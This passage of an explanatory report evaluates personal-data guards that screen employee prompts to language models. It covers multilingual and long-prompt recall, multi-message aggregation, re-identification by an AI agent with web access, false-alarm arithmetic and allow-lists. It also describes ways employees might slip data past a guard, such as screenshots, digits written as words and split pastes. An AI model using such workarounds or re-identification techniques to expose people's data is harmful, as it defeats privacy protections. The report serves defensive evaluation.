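Uppala's results may still reflect a real weakness. The seven languages in Latin script averaged 0.212, several times the scores for Farsi and Ukrainian on the same kind of text. Uppala checked whether the filter splits words in these scripts into too many tokens, but this explained little of the difference. Farsi averages 1.65 tokens per word, close to 1.40 for English, and Hindi scored much higher than Farsi despite averaging 1.94. Gaps in the training data seem a more likely explanation. Neither test measures how well the filter finds a private customer's name in a Ukrainian email.

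De Bourcy and colleagues found smaller differences between languages in their own tests. When they put a clue before the personal data, recall was 0.956 in English but between 0.715 (Turkish) and 0.821 (Korean) in 11 other languages. On PII-Masking-300k, the filter missed 6.3% of the personal data in Dutch texts and 3.5% in English ones. A municipality like Eindhoven should therefore not rely on English results.

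Rules for email addresses and IBANs work in any language, but context words need translating. The Dutch labels "Telefoonnummer" and "Mobiel" match none of the words that Presidio looks for by default. XLM-RoBERTa's results in French, German and Spanish suggest that fine-tuning may take few examples. A general language model may need no examples. In Krčo and colleagues' test, when GPT-4.1 masked the text, it still identified about a quarter of the people, whether the text was in English, Spanish or Chinese. When Presidio masked the text, GPT-4.1 identified 48% of the people in English but 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese.

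### Long prompts

Whole-prompt guards become much less reliable as a prompt gets longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and measured how many the guards still caught.

| Guard | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 88% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 7% |
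| Average of 15 guards and modes | 76% | 25% |

To test whether length alone caused the drop in recall, the researchers also filled the whole prompt with copies of the harmful text. Average recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so the main cause is dilution, meaning that the harmful text makes up a smaller share of a longer prompt. The test covered harmful content in general, not personal data, but one customer's phone number in a long report makes up an even smaller share of the text.

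Splitting the prompt reverses much of the loss. Chen and colleagues had guards check pieces of at most 512 words and flagged the whole prompt if any piece failed. For the longest prompts, this raised the average F1 of six guards from 0.40 to 0.79. Covering 32,768 words this way takes at least 64 checks, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

Dilution probably matters less for span detectors, because they score each part of the text separately. But many accept only short inputs, and if software cuts off the rest, that text goes unchecked. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that uses overlapping windows instead. Each window has 4,096 tokens and starts 2,048 tokens after the previous one, so four windows cover a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The overlap ensures that every phone number appears whole in at least one window, but it doesn't help when the number's heading or definition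 is several windows away.

### Details spread over several messages

Many guards check each message separately, but the application usually sends the model the whole conversation with each new message. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who mentions a name in the second message, a city in the fourth, an employer in the fifth and an income in the seventh. A company might reasonably allow any one of these, but together they probably identify the customer.

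Panjwani's remedy is a register of every type of detail that has appeared in the conversation. Each type has a weight, such as 0.6 for a name, 0.5 for a location and 0.3 for an organisation. The risk score also rises with the number of types that appear together:

Score = sum of the weights × (1 + 0.3 × number of other types)

The name alone scores 0.6. Adding the city gives (0.6 + 0.5) × 1.3 = 1.43, and adding the employer gives (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3) × 1.6 = 2.24. This exceeds the threshold of 2.0, so at the fifth message the software replaces the details throughout the conversation with invented ones.

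In four synthetic conversations of 7 to 10 messages, Presidio let through three to six types of data, and Panjwani reports that the new system let through none. That second figure is too low because the system forwards messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold. In the bank example, the provider already has the customer's name and city by the time the software replaces them. A lower threshold would trigger replacement sooner. Masking every name from the first message, as Presidio can, would avoid the delay for names.

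The register also depends on the detector that fills it. Panjwani notes that the detector misses a workplace the user describes but doesn't name. It could also miss a phone number split across two messages, since neither half looks like a phone number. Checking each new message together with the last few would catch the complete number, but the provider would already have the first half.

### Images and audio

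Employees also upload screenshots, photographs of documents and recordings of calls. A text detector finds nothing in them unless other software first extracts the words. FutureAGI's Protect can check images and audio directly, and Avinash and colleagues report a privacy score for each. The table covers the version of Protect that gives its verdict before an explanation. The counts are inferred from the F1 scores, and those for audio are approximate.

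| Input | Violations caught | Harmless items flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 105 of 121 | 55 of 374 | 0.747 |
| Images | 116 of 136 | 60 of 862 | 0.744 |
| Audio | 101 of 121 | 175 of 374 | 0.509 |

Protect missed about 15% of the violations in images and 17% in audio, compared with 13% in text. The low F1 for audio comes mostly from false alarms, since Protect flagged nearly half of the harmless recordings. The version that gives only a verdict had a higher F1 on both, at 0.783 for images and 0.604 for audio.

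These results are a weak guide to office use. Avinash and colleagues made the recordings by having a speech program read their text examples aloud, and added background noise to some, so no speaker hesitates or corrects a digit. Some of the images come from VizWiz-Priv, a collection of photographs taken by blind people that probably contains few screenshots of customer databases.

For contact data, converting the image or recording to text and running a text detector on it may work just as well. A transcript loses the speaker's tone, as Avinash and colleagues object, but a detector doesn't need tone to find a phone number. Transcripts and scans also contain numbers written as words, odd spaces and line breaks, which detectors handle badly, so the software should tidy the text first.

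### People identifiable without contact data

A guard can find every name and number and still leave enough to identify someone. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a text that still contains "37-year-old", "female", "nephrologist" and "Brisbane" after masking. Each detail fits many people, but few are likely to fit all four. Lists of contact data include none of these except perhaps the city.

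Krčo and colleagues measured this risk with invented people based on US census data. They counted a person as identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the search to fewer than five people. When the text stated the details in standard form, the masking tools usually removed the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from details such as occupation, date of birth and state. When the text only implied such details, masking reduced the share of people GPT-4.1 identified only from 32% to 28%.

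Public information makes such details more revealing. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations, then gave the conversations to an AI agent with web access. The agent correctly named one of the users by combining clues about workplace, research topic, location and career dates. The researchers could confirm this because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people. The agent also identified six scientists from a separate set of redacted interviews. These cases show that such identification is possible, but Ko and colleagues say the cases cannot show how often it would happen.

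Rules are of little use here because no single detail identifies a person. Using language models to rewrite the text can help. Krčo and colleagues tested a method in which one model guesses personal details from the text, another rewrites it to prevent those guesses, and the two steps repeat. For details in standard form, the method cut the share of people identified to 2% when the researchers specified exactly which kinds of detail to hide. With an incomplete list, the share was 44%, no better than the average for simpler tools. For implied details, the share was 18% with the full list and 22% with the incomplete one.

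Rewriting also removes facts the task may need. A youth-care file like those in Eindhoven may describe a child's age, school, illness and family, and a summary without these details would be useless to a social worker. Masking only the child's name and address would leave those details in the prompt, so the municipality would do better to keep such files off public AI sites.

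## False alarms in ordinary business work

Office text is full of contact data because people need it to do their work. An email signature gives a name, a job title, a direct line and a mobile number, and a thread of ten replies may repeat it ten times. An invoice shows the supplier's address and bank account next to an invoice number, a purchase order number and a tax number. A support ticket contains a callback number and a serial number, and a sales email may name half a dozen people at the customer's company. Employees paste this text into a language model to draft a reply or chase a payment, and the result usually has to include some of the same details.

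A guard that finds contact data reliably will therefore raise an alarm on many prompts that the company has no wish to stop.

### Three kinds of false alarm

Some alarms are recognition errors, in which the guard misidentifies the text it marks. For example, Presidio can report the clerk's order number, 2079460188, as a phone number and as a patient number. Language models make such errors too. Brynjólfsson and colleagues mention the John Hancock Center, a building whose name contains a person's name. Privacy Filter had low precision on text in the phonetic alphabet, which de Bourcy and colleagues attribute to words such as "charlie" and "oscar" that look like names. It could therefore report several people's names in a call transcript where a customer is spelling out a booking reference.

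In other false alarms, the detector identifies the data correctly, but the data is not personal or not private. Examples are the supplier's IBAN, a public switchboard number and an address like info@example.com.

Finally, a guard may correctly identify personal data but raise an alarm about a legitimate use. Priya Shah's email address is personal data, but if the employer's policy and contract allow the user to send her details to this provider for this purpose, the alarm interrupts work unnecessarily.

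| Detected item | Why the alarm is false | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, reported as a phone number | Recognition error | A stricter pattern, or a prefix such as ORD- |
| Supplier's IBAN | The account is not personal | An allow-list, or a separate label for company accounts |
| Shah's name, email address and phone number | Legitimate use, if the employer permits it | A rule that takes account of the policy, the recipient and the task |

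Most published tests count only recognition errors as false alarms. If a benchmark labels every email address, an alarm about info@example.com counts as correct. Lists of data types also don't show whether an employee had permission. A vendor can therefore report high precision for a guard that customers find unusable.

### How rare violations produce mostly false alarms

Even a fairly accurate guard gives mostly false alarms when few prompts break the rules. Avinash and colleagues tested the guard Protect on privacy texts, 24% of which were violations. Its published F1 and accuracy imply that it caught 86.8% of the violations and flagged 14.7% of the harmless texts, so about two-thirds of its alarms were correct.

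Suppose instead that 2% of a company's prompts are violations. This share is an assumption, and each company would have to measure its own. Of 10,000 prompts, 200 are then violations and 9,800 are harmless:

correct alarms = 200 × 0.868 = 174

false alarms = 9,800 × 0.147 = 1,441

precision = 174 ÷ (174 + 1,441) = 11%

A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 1,615 alarms would need 27 hours, and the guard would still have missed 26 violations. If 10% of prompts contained violations, precision would be 40%.

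The next table keeps recall and the 2% share fixed and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 174 | 1,441 | 11% |
| 5% | 174 | 490 | 26% |
| 1% | 174 | 98 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 174 | 10 | 95% |

The false-positive rate must fall below about 1.8% for most alarms to be correct. A company usually cannot reach that rate by raising the threshold alone, because recall falls as well. GPT-4.1 flagged fewer prompts than Protect on the same test, with a false-positive rate of 6.7% and recall of 60%. At those rates, the 10,000 prompts would produce 119 correct alarms and 655 false ones, a precision of 15%.

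Better recognition does not solve the problem either. Suppose that 30% of the harmless prompts contain a supplier's or business customer's contact details, and that a detector flags 95% of all prompts with contact data. It would raise 190 correct alarms and about 2,800 false ones, even if it never mistook an order number for a phone number. Measured against the company's policy, its precision would be 6%. A detector with higher recall would raise even more false alarms about business contacts.

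The "false-positive rates" of 40–55% that Uppala gives for Privacy Filter can't be used in this calculation, because they are the share of the filter's marks that are wrong. Applying the 54% for English customer-support text to the 9,800 harmless prompts would give about 5,300 false alarms, but the real number could be much lower or higher, depending on how many prompts contain something that the filter mistakes for personal data.

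### SafeGPT's test on business prompts

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built for company use. The guard first searches the prompt for patterns such as card numbers and access keys. A second stage uses a model that recognises names and other entities from context, and a third compares the prompt with a map of the company's projects and documents. Depending on the risk, the guard blocks the prompt, asks the employee to confirm, or replaces the sensitive words. A separate filter checks the language model's answer.

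The SafeGPT paper reports 92% precision and 87% recall in its introduction and conclusion, and its introduction puts false positives below 12%. The paper's tables do not support these figures. The tables cover three synthetic tests, one each for simple personal data, policy violations and business scenarios. Pooling the tests gives a precision of about 82% and a recall of 80%.

SafeGPT caught 42 of 60 unsafe prompts containing simple personal data, a recall of 70%, while pattern matching alone caught 40. Desai and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time.

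| Version of SafeGPT | Unsafe prompts caught (of 60) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42 | 70% |
| Without patterns | 9 | 15% |
| Without the entity model | 42 | 70% |
| Without the company map | 42 | 70% |
| Without the filter on answers | 40 | 67% |

The two extra catches came from the filter on answers, which runs after the language model has received the prompt. Before the prompt was sent, the full system did no better than patterns alone.

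None of these versions flagged a harmless prompt, but the test had only about 40 of them. That result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 7%, which would mean nearly 700 false alarms in the 10,000-prompt example.

The business test is more relevant to office work, and its results were much worse. It covered healthcare, finance and company secrets, and the published percentages imply that it had 22 unsafe prompts and 28 harmless ones.

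| System | Unsafe prompts caught (of 22) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 28) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGPT | 15 | 22 | 41% |
| Patterns alone | 15 | 14 | 52% |
| Keyword blocking | 22 | 14 | 61% |
| Entity model alone | 6 | 0 | 100% |

SafeGPT flagged 79% of the harmless prompts. It caught no more unsafe prompts than patterns alone, and a simple keyword list caught more unsafe prompts while flagging fewer harmless ones. Because the test included only 28 harmless prompts, the true rate of false alarms for similar text could be from about 60% to 90%. Even at 60%, SafeGPT would stop most ordinary work.

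Desai and colleagues describe this over-blocking as a deliberate choice to protect company secrets. Most of the false alarms they read concerned internal project names or general technical terms, so the 79% is weak evidence about contact data in particular. It does show that a guard can over-block when it treats words as sensitive because they appear in the company's own documents. Employees use those words all day, just as a sales team uses its customers' names.

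The paper also describes gentler responses. In one example, an employee asks for help planning "Project OrionX", and SafeGPT replaces the name with a placeholder and lets the request through. Masking makes a false alarm less disruptive, but an employee who needs an answer about that particular project still gets a worse one.

### Allow-lists

Allow-lists work best for the company's own details, which are few and rarely change. Besides its IBAN, the supplier can list its switchboard number and its generic email addresses.

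A company can also allow whole email domains, such as its own and those of its regular suppliers, so that one entry covers thousands of addresses. If Shah works for Hill Ltd and Hill Ltd's domain is on the list, the guard ignores her address even if it isn't listed individually.

But even if the guard allows her email address, it may still block the prompt because her signature also contains her name, her mobile number and perhaps a street address. Allowing every mobile number that appears near an approved domain would let hers through, but it would also let through a private number that a colleague mentions in the same email.

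The domain of an email address shows where someone works but not what the message is about. When an employee complains about a manager or forwards a doctor's note to human resources, the email comes from the company's own domain. If the guard relies only on email addresses to detect prompts containing such messages, it will miss them once that domain is allowed. Domains such as gmail.com can't go on the list, although sole traders and small suppliers often use them for business.

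Allow-lists also need upkeep, because a company may stop working with a supplier or a phone number may pass to someone else. Each entry should therefore have an owner and an expiry date, particularly when an employee added it just to get rid of an alarm.

### Telling business details from private ones

A trained detector could instead learn to recognise business details that were not in its training data. OpenAI's internal version of Privacy Filter has separate labels for private and public details, which would help with a switchboard number, but many business details fit neither label. Shah's direct line at Hill Ltd, for example, may not be published anywhere, yet she gives it to every supplier. A company would need at least a third label, for business contacts.

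*ReCoPII* (Lee, 2026) tested whether a detector can learn this kind of distinction. One of its examples closely resembles the clerk's IBAN. A financial document contains two bank accounts connected with the same company, one used to pay an employee's salary and the other to collect insurance premiums. The two numbers look alike, but only the salary account is private.

Lee built 1,857 synthetic Korean documents, including contracts, support cases and medical texts. Each records how the details relate to people and organisations. A detail is labelled "keep" only if the text connects it to something and none of those connections reveals personal information. Otherwise it is labelled "mask". Four people checked a sample without seeing the labels and agreed with 88% of the "keep" labels. When Lee labelled details by SPY's rule, under which only the author's data is private, they agreed with 26%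 of the "keep" labels, partly because that rule leaves other people's private numbers visible.

The table shows one detector's results on 404 test documents. GPT-4o-mini received the details that detector found and judged their connections to people. A fixed rule then turned those judgements into decisions.

| Method | Masked details that could have stayed | Left private details at least partly visible |
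|---|---|---|
| Detector masks everything it finds | 98.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini judges, with no examples | 62.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini judges, with three examples | 28.3% | 24.3% |
| Detector trained on Lee's labels | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The detector that went by type alone masked nearly everything that could have stayed visible. GPT-4o-mini reduced this over-masking but left more private details visible. Training the detector on the labels improved both figures. Some of the improvement in the last column probably comes from the training documents rather than their labels, since the original detector had learned from short Korean dialogues.

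The trained detector had an easier test than it would face in an office. Lee created the "keep" examples by adding sentences to existing documents, and 1,734 of the 1,750 details that could have stayed were in those added sentences, so a detector might partly learn to recognise their style. On documents written entirely by a different process, the trained detectors masked 11% to 34% of the details that could have stayed. That is still far better than the 89% or more for detection by type. However, a company should expect results closer to the 11% to 34% range than to 1.4%, and should test on its own emails and invoices.

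Even a perfect detector of this kind is limited to the information in the text. The clerk's original prompt doesn't show whether Shah is a private customer, so under Lee's rule the cautious choice is to mask her details. People have the same difficulty. In the user study by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, some participants redacted nearly every item that depended on context, while others redacted hardly any. Two employees who label prompts for training may therefore disagree about which alarms are false, so the company has to settle its policy before training a detector to follow it.

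### Judging what the task needs

A different approach is to ask whether the model needs a detail, whoever it belongs to. *Need to Know* (2026) applies this to a small local model that prepares prompts for a larger remote one. The local model should pass on a detail only if the remote model needs it for the task. For the clerk's reminder, the remote model needs neither Shah's phone number nor the supplier's IBAN, so the local model would withhold both. The false alarm about the IBAN remains, but it is harmless if the software restores the IBAN in the finished letter.

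In *CAPID*, Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether personal details are relevant to a question. In one example, a warehouse supervisor with back pain mentions living in Springfield with two children and asks how to feel less tired after long shifts. The job and the back pain matter to the answer, but the town and the children do not. On 150 real questions from Reddit, their larger model correctly judged the relevance of 80% of the details it had located, compared with 69% for GPT-4.1-mini. The larger model had reached 93% on their synthetic test. It recognised only 68% of the unneeded Reddit details as unnecessary, so roughly a third would still have gone to the provider.

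In their dataset, almost no question needs a name, and none needs an identifying number. This is partly a result of the design, so it doesn't by itself justify always masking both. The researchers generated questions around pairs of relevant details and left names and numbers out of those pairs. All the questions also ask for advice. An employee who asks which of two customers has the duplicate account needs the model to tell one customer's name and number from the other's.

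In *PII-Bench*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models did much worse than people on a similar task. Each test item pairs a description of one or more people with a question, and the model has to pick out the details needed to answer it. For descriptions of one person, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.63 with a simple instruction and 0.72 with the best prompting method, while trained graduate students reached 0.95. Two small models that a company could run itself scored 0.33 and 0.41 with the simple instruction.

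The models did much better when they received a list of the personal details and only had to choose from it. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.84, and the score of the better small model, with about 7 billion parameters, rose from 0.41 to 0.77. Shen and colleagues consider this setup unrealistic because such a list is seldom available. A company that already runs a span detector has such a list, though it will contain the detector's mistakes. Long email threads would remain difficult, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when a description involved more than five people.

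Shen and colleagues also measured how masking affects the answers. Masking every detail lowered the answers' usefulness score from 1.00 to 0.52. Masking only the unneeded details lowered it to 0.89 and still hid 83% of the personal data.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, found a more favourable result for masking. They started from the most heavily masked version of a prompt and restored details step by step until the answer was good enough. With GPT-5, 85.7% of the personal details in real consumer prompts could be removed, 8.6% could be made more general, such as "a city in the U.S." in place of New York, and 5.7% had to stay. With the smallest model tested, only 19.3% could be removed.

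The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their methods differed. Shen and colleagues wrote each question around one to three specific details, so masking everything necessarily removed something the answer required. Zhou and colleagues used real requests and restored the original details to each answer before judging it. Many office requests, such as the payment reminder, are more like the ones Zhou and colleagues used.

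A company can't use Zhou and colleagues' search as a guard, because for these prompts the search compares each answer with the answer to the unmasked prompt. The company would have to send the personal data to find out whether it needed to. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict the right amount of masking in advance, the models usually left in too much personal detail, often making a detail more general when they could have removed it.

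A task may also need personal data that the supplier isn't permitted to send. To check whether two customer records refer to the same person, for example, the model may need both full names and both addresses, but the supplier may have promised those customers that their details would stay in-house. A guard that checks only whether the task needs the details would let them through, so it requires a policy that can overrule it.

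### How employees respond to wrong warnings

When only 11% of warnings are correct, an employee who clicks through every one is right almost nine times out of ten. Employees may learn this quickly and stop reading the warnings. They could then click through one about a private customer's bank account, as they did with the previous eight about suppliers.

The guard studies described here offer little direct evidence of how far this goes. Avinash, Lee and Uppala all ran their systems on stored texts, with no employee waiting for an answer. *SafeGPT* reports a satisfaction score above 4 out of 5 and a 34% monthly reduction in false positives from user feedback, but it includes no data for either figure. It also states that Desai and colleagues did not examine how users adapt over time. The Eindhoven uploads are indirect evidence, because a law firm's note attributed them partly to convenience,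 and clicking through a warning is also convenient.

Employees may ignore so many warnings from a guard with frequent false alarms that a company would prevent more disclosures by choosing one with lower recall. To illustrate with invented response rates, suppose employees follow one in four warnings from the guard with 11% precision. Its 174 correct alarms then prevent about 44 of the 200 violations. A less sensitive guard might catch 120 violations and raise 80 false alarms. If employees trust it enough to follow three in four warnings, it prevents 90 violations.

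If the guard blocks prompts outright, employees can't click through, but they may find a way around it. The clerk could type the reminder into a personal phone, where the employer has no guard and the provider's consumer terms apply. An employee could upload a screenshot, write the digits as words or paste a long email in several pieces. Each workaround turns an accidental disclosure into a deliberate one that the company is less likely to notice.

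A company can check its own logs for signs that false alarms are causing problems. If employees override correct and false alarms equally often, they are probably not reading them. If use of the approved assistant falls after a new rule takes effect, employees may have switched to other tools. Repeated attempts at the same prompt with small changes suggest that an employee can't tell what triggered the alarm.

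### The case for strict blocking

There is a good argument for strict guards. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, whereas an organisation can't reliably recall personal data once it has sent it, as Eindhoven found. Uppala makes the same argument for Privacy Filter, saying that its tendency to mark too much is desirable where missing personal data is worse than masking too much.

The arithmetic can support this view even when precision is low. At 11% precision, each correct alarm comes with about eight false ones. If each false alarm takes two minutes, the company spends about 17 minutes of work for each violation it catches. That time is easy to justify if it keeps a child's care file off a public website, but harder to justify for a supplier's work email address, which may already be in the signature of every message the supplier sends.

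De Bourcy and colleagues warn that both kinds of error can be harmful in medical, legal, financial and personnel work, because too much masking removes context that people need for a decision. Hiding an account number in a payment dispute or a name in a medical referral could lead to a mistake far more serious than a two-minute delay. The 17-minute estimate also assumes that employees comply. If strict blocking leads them to use their own phones instead, the company still has the disruption of false alarms but loses the protection.

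A strict guard is easier to defend if it masks personal details instead of blocking the whole prompt. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that a strong model can often work without most of these details, so a false alarm that only replaces Shah's phone number with a placeholder may not inconvenience the clerk at all.

An organization can set different levels of strictness for different departments. Eindhoven could block every prompt from its youth-care department that contains a name, and accept the interruptions. The same rule would stop nearly every email in its purchasing department, which writes to suppliers all day.
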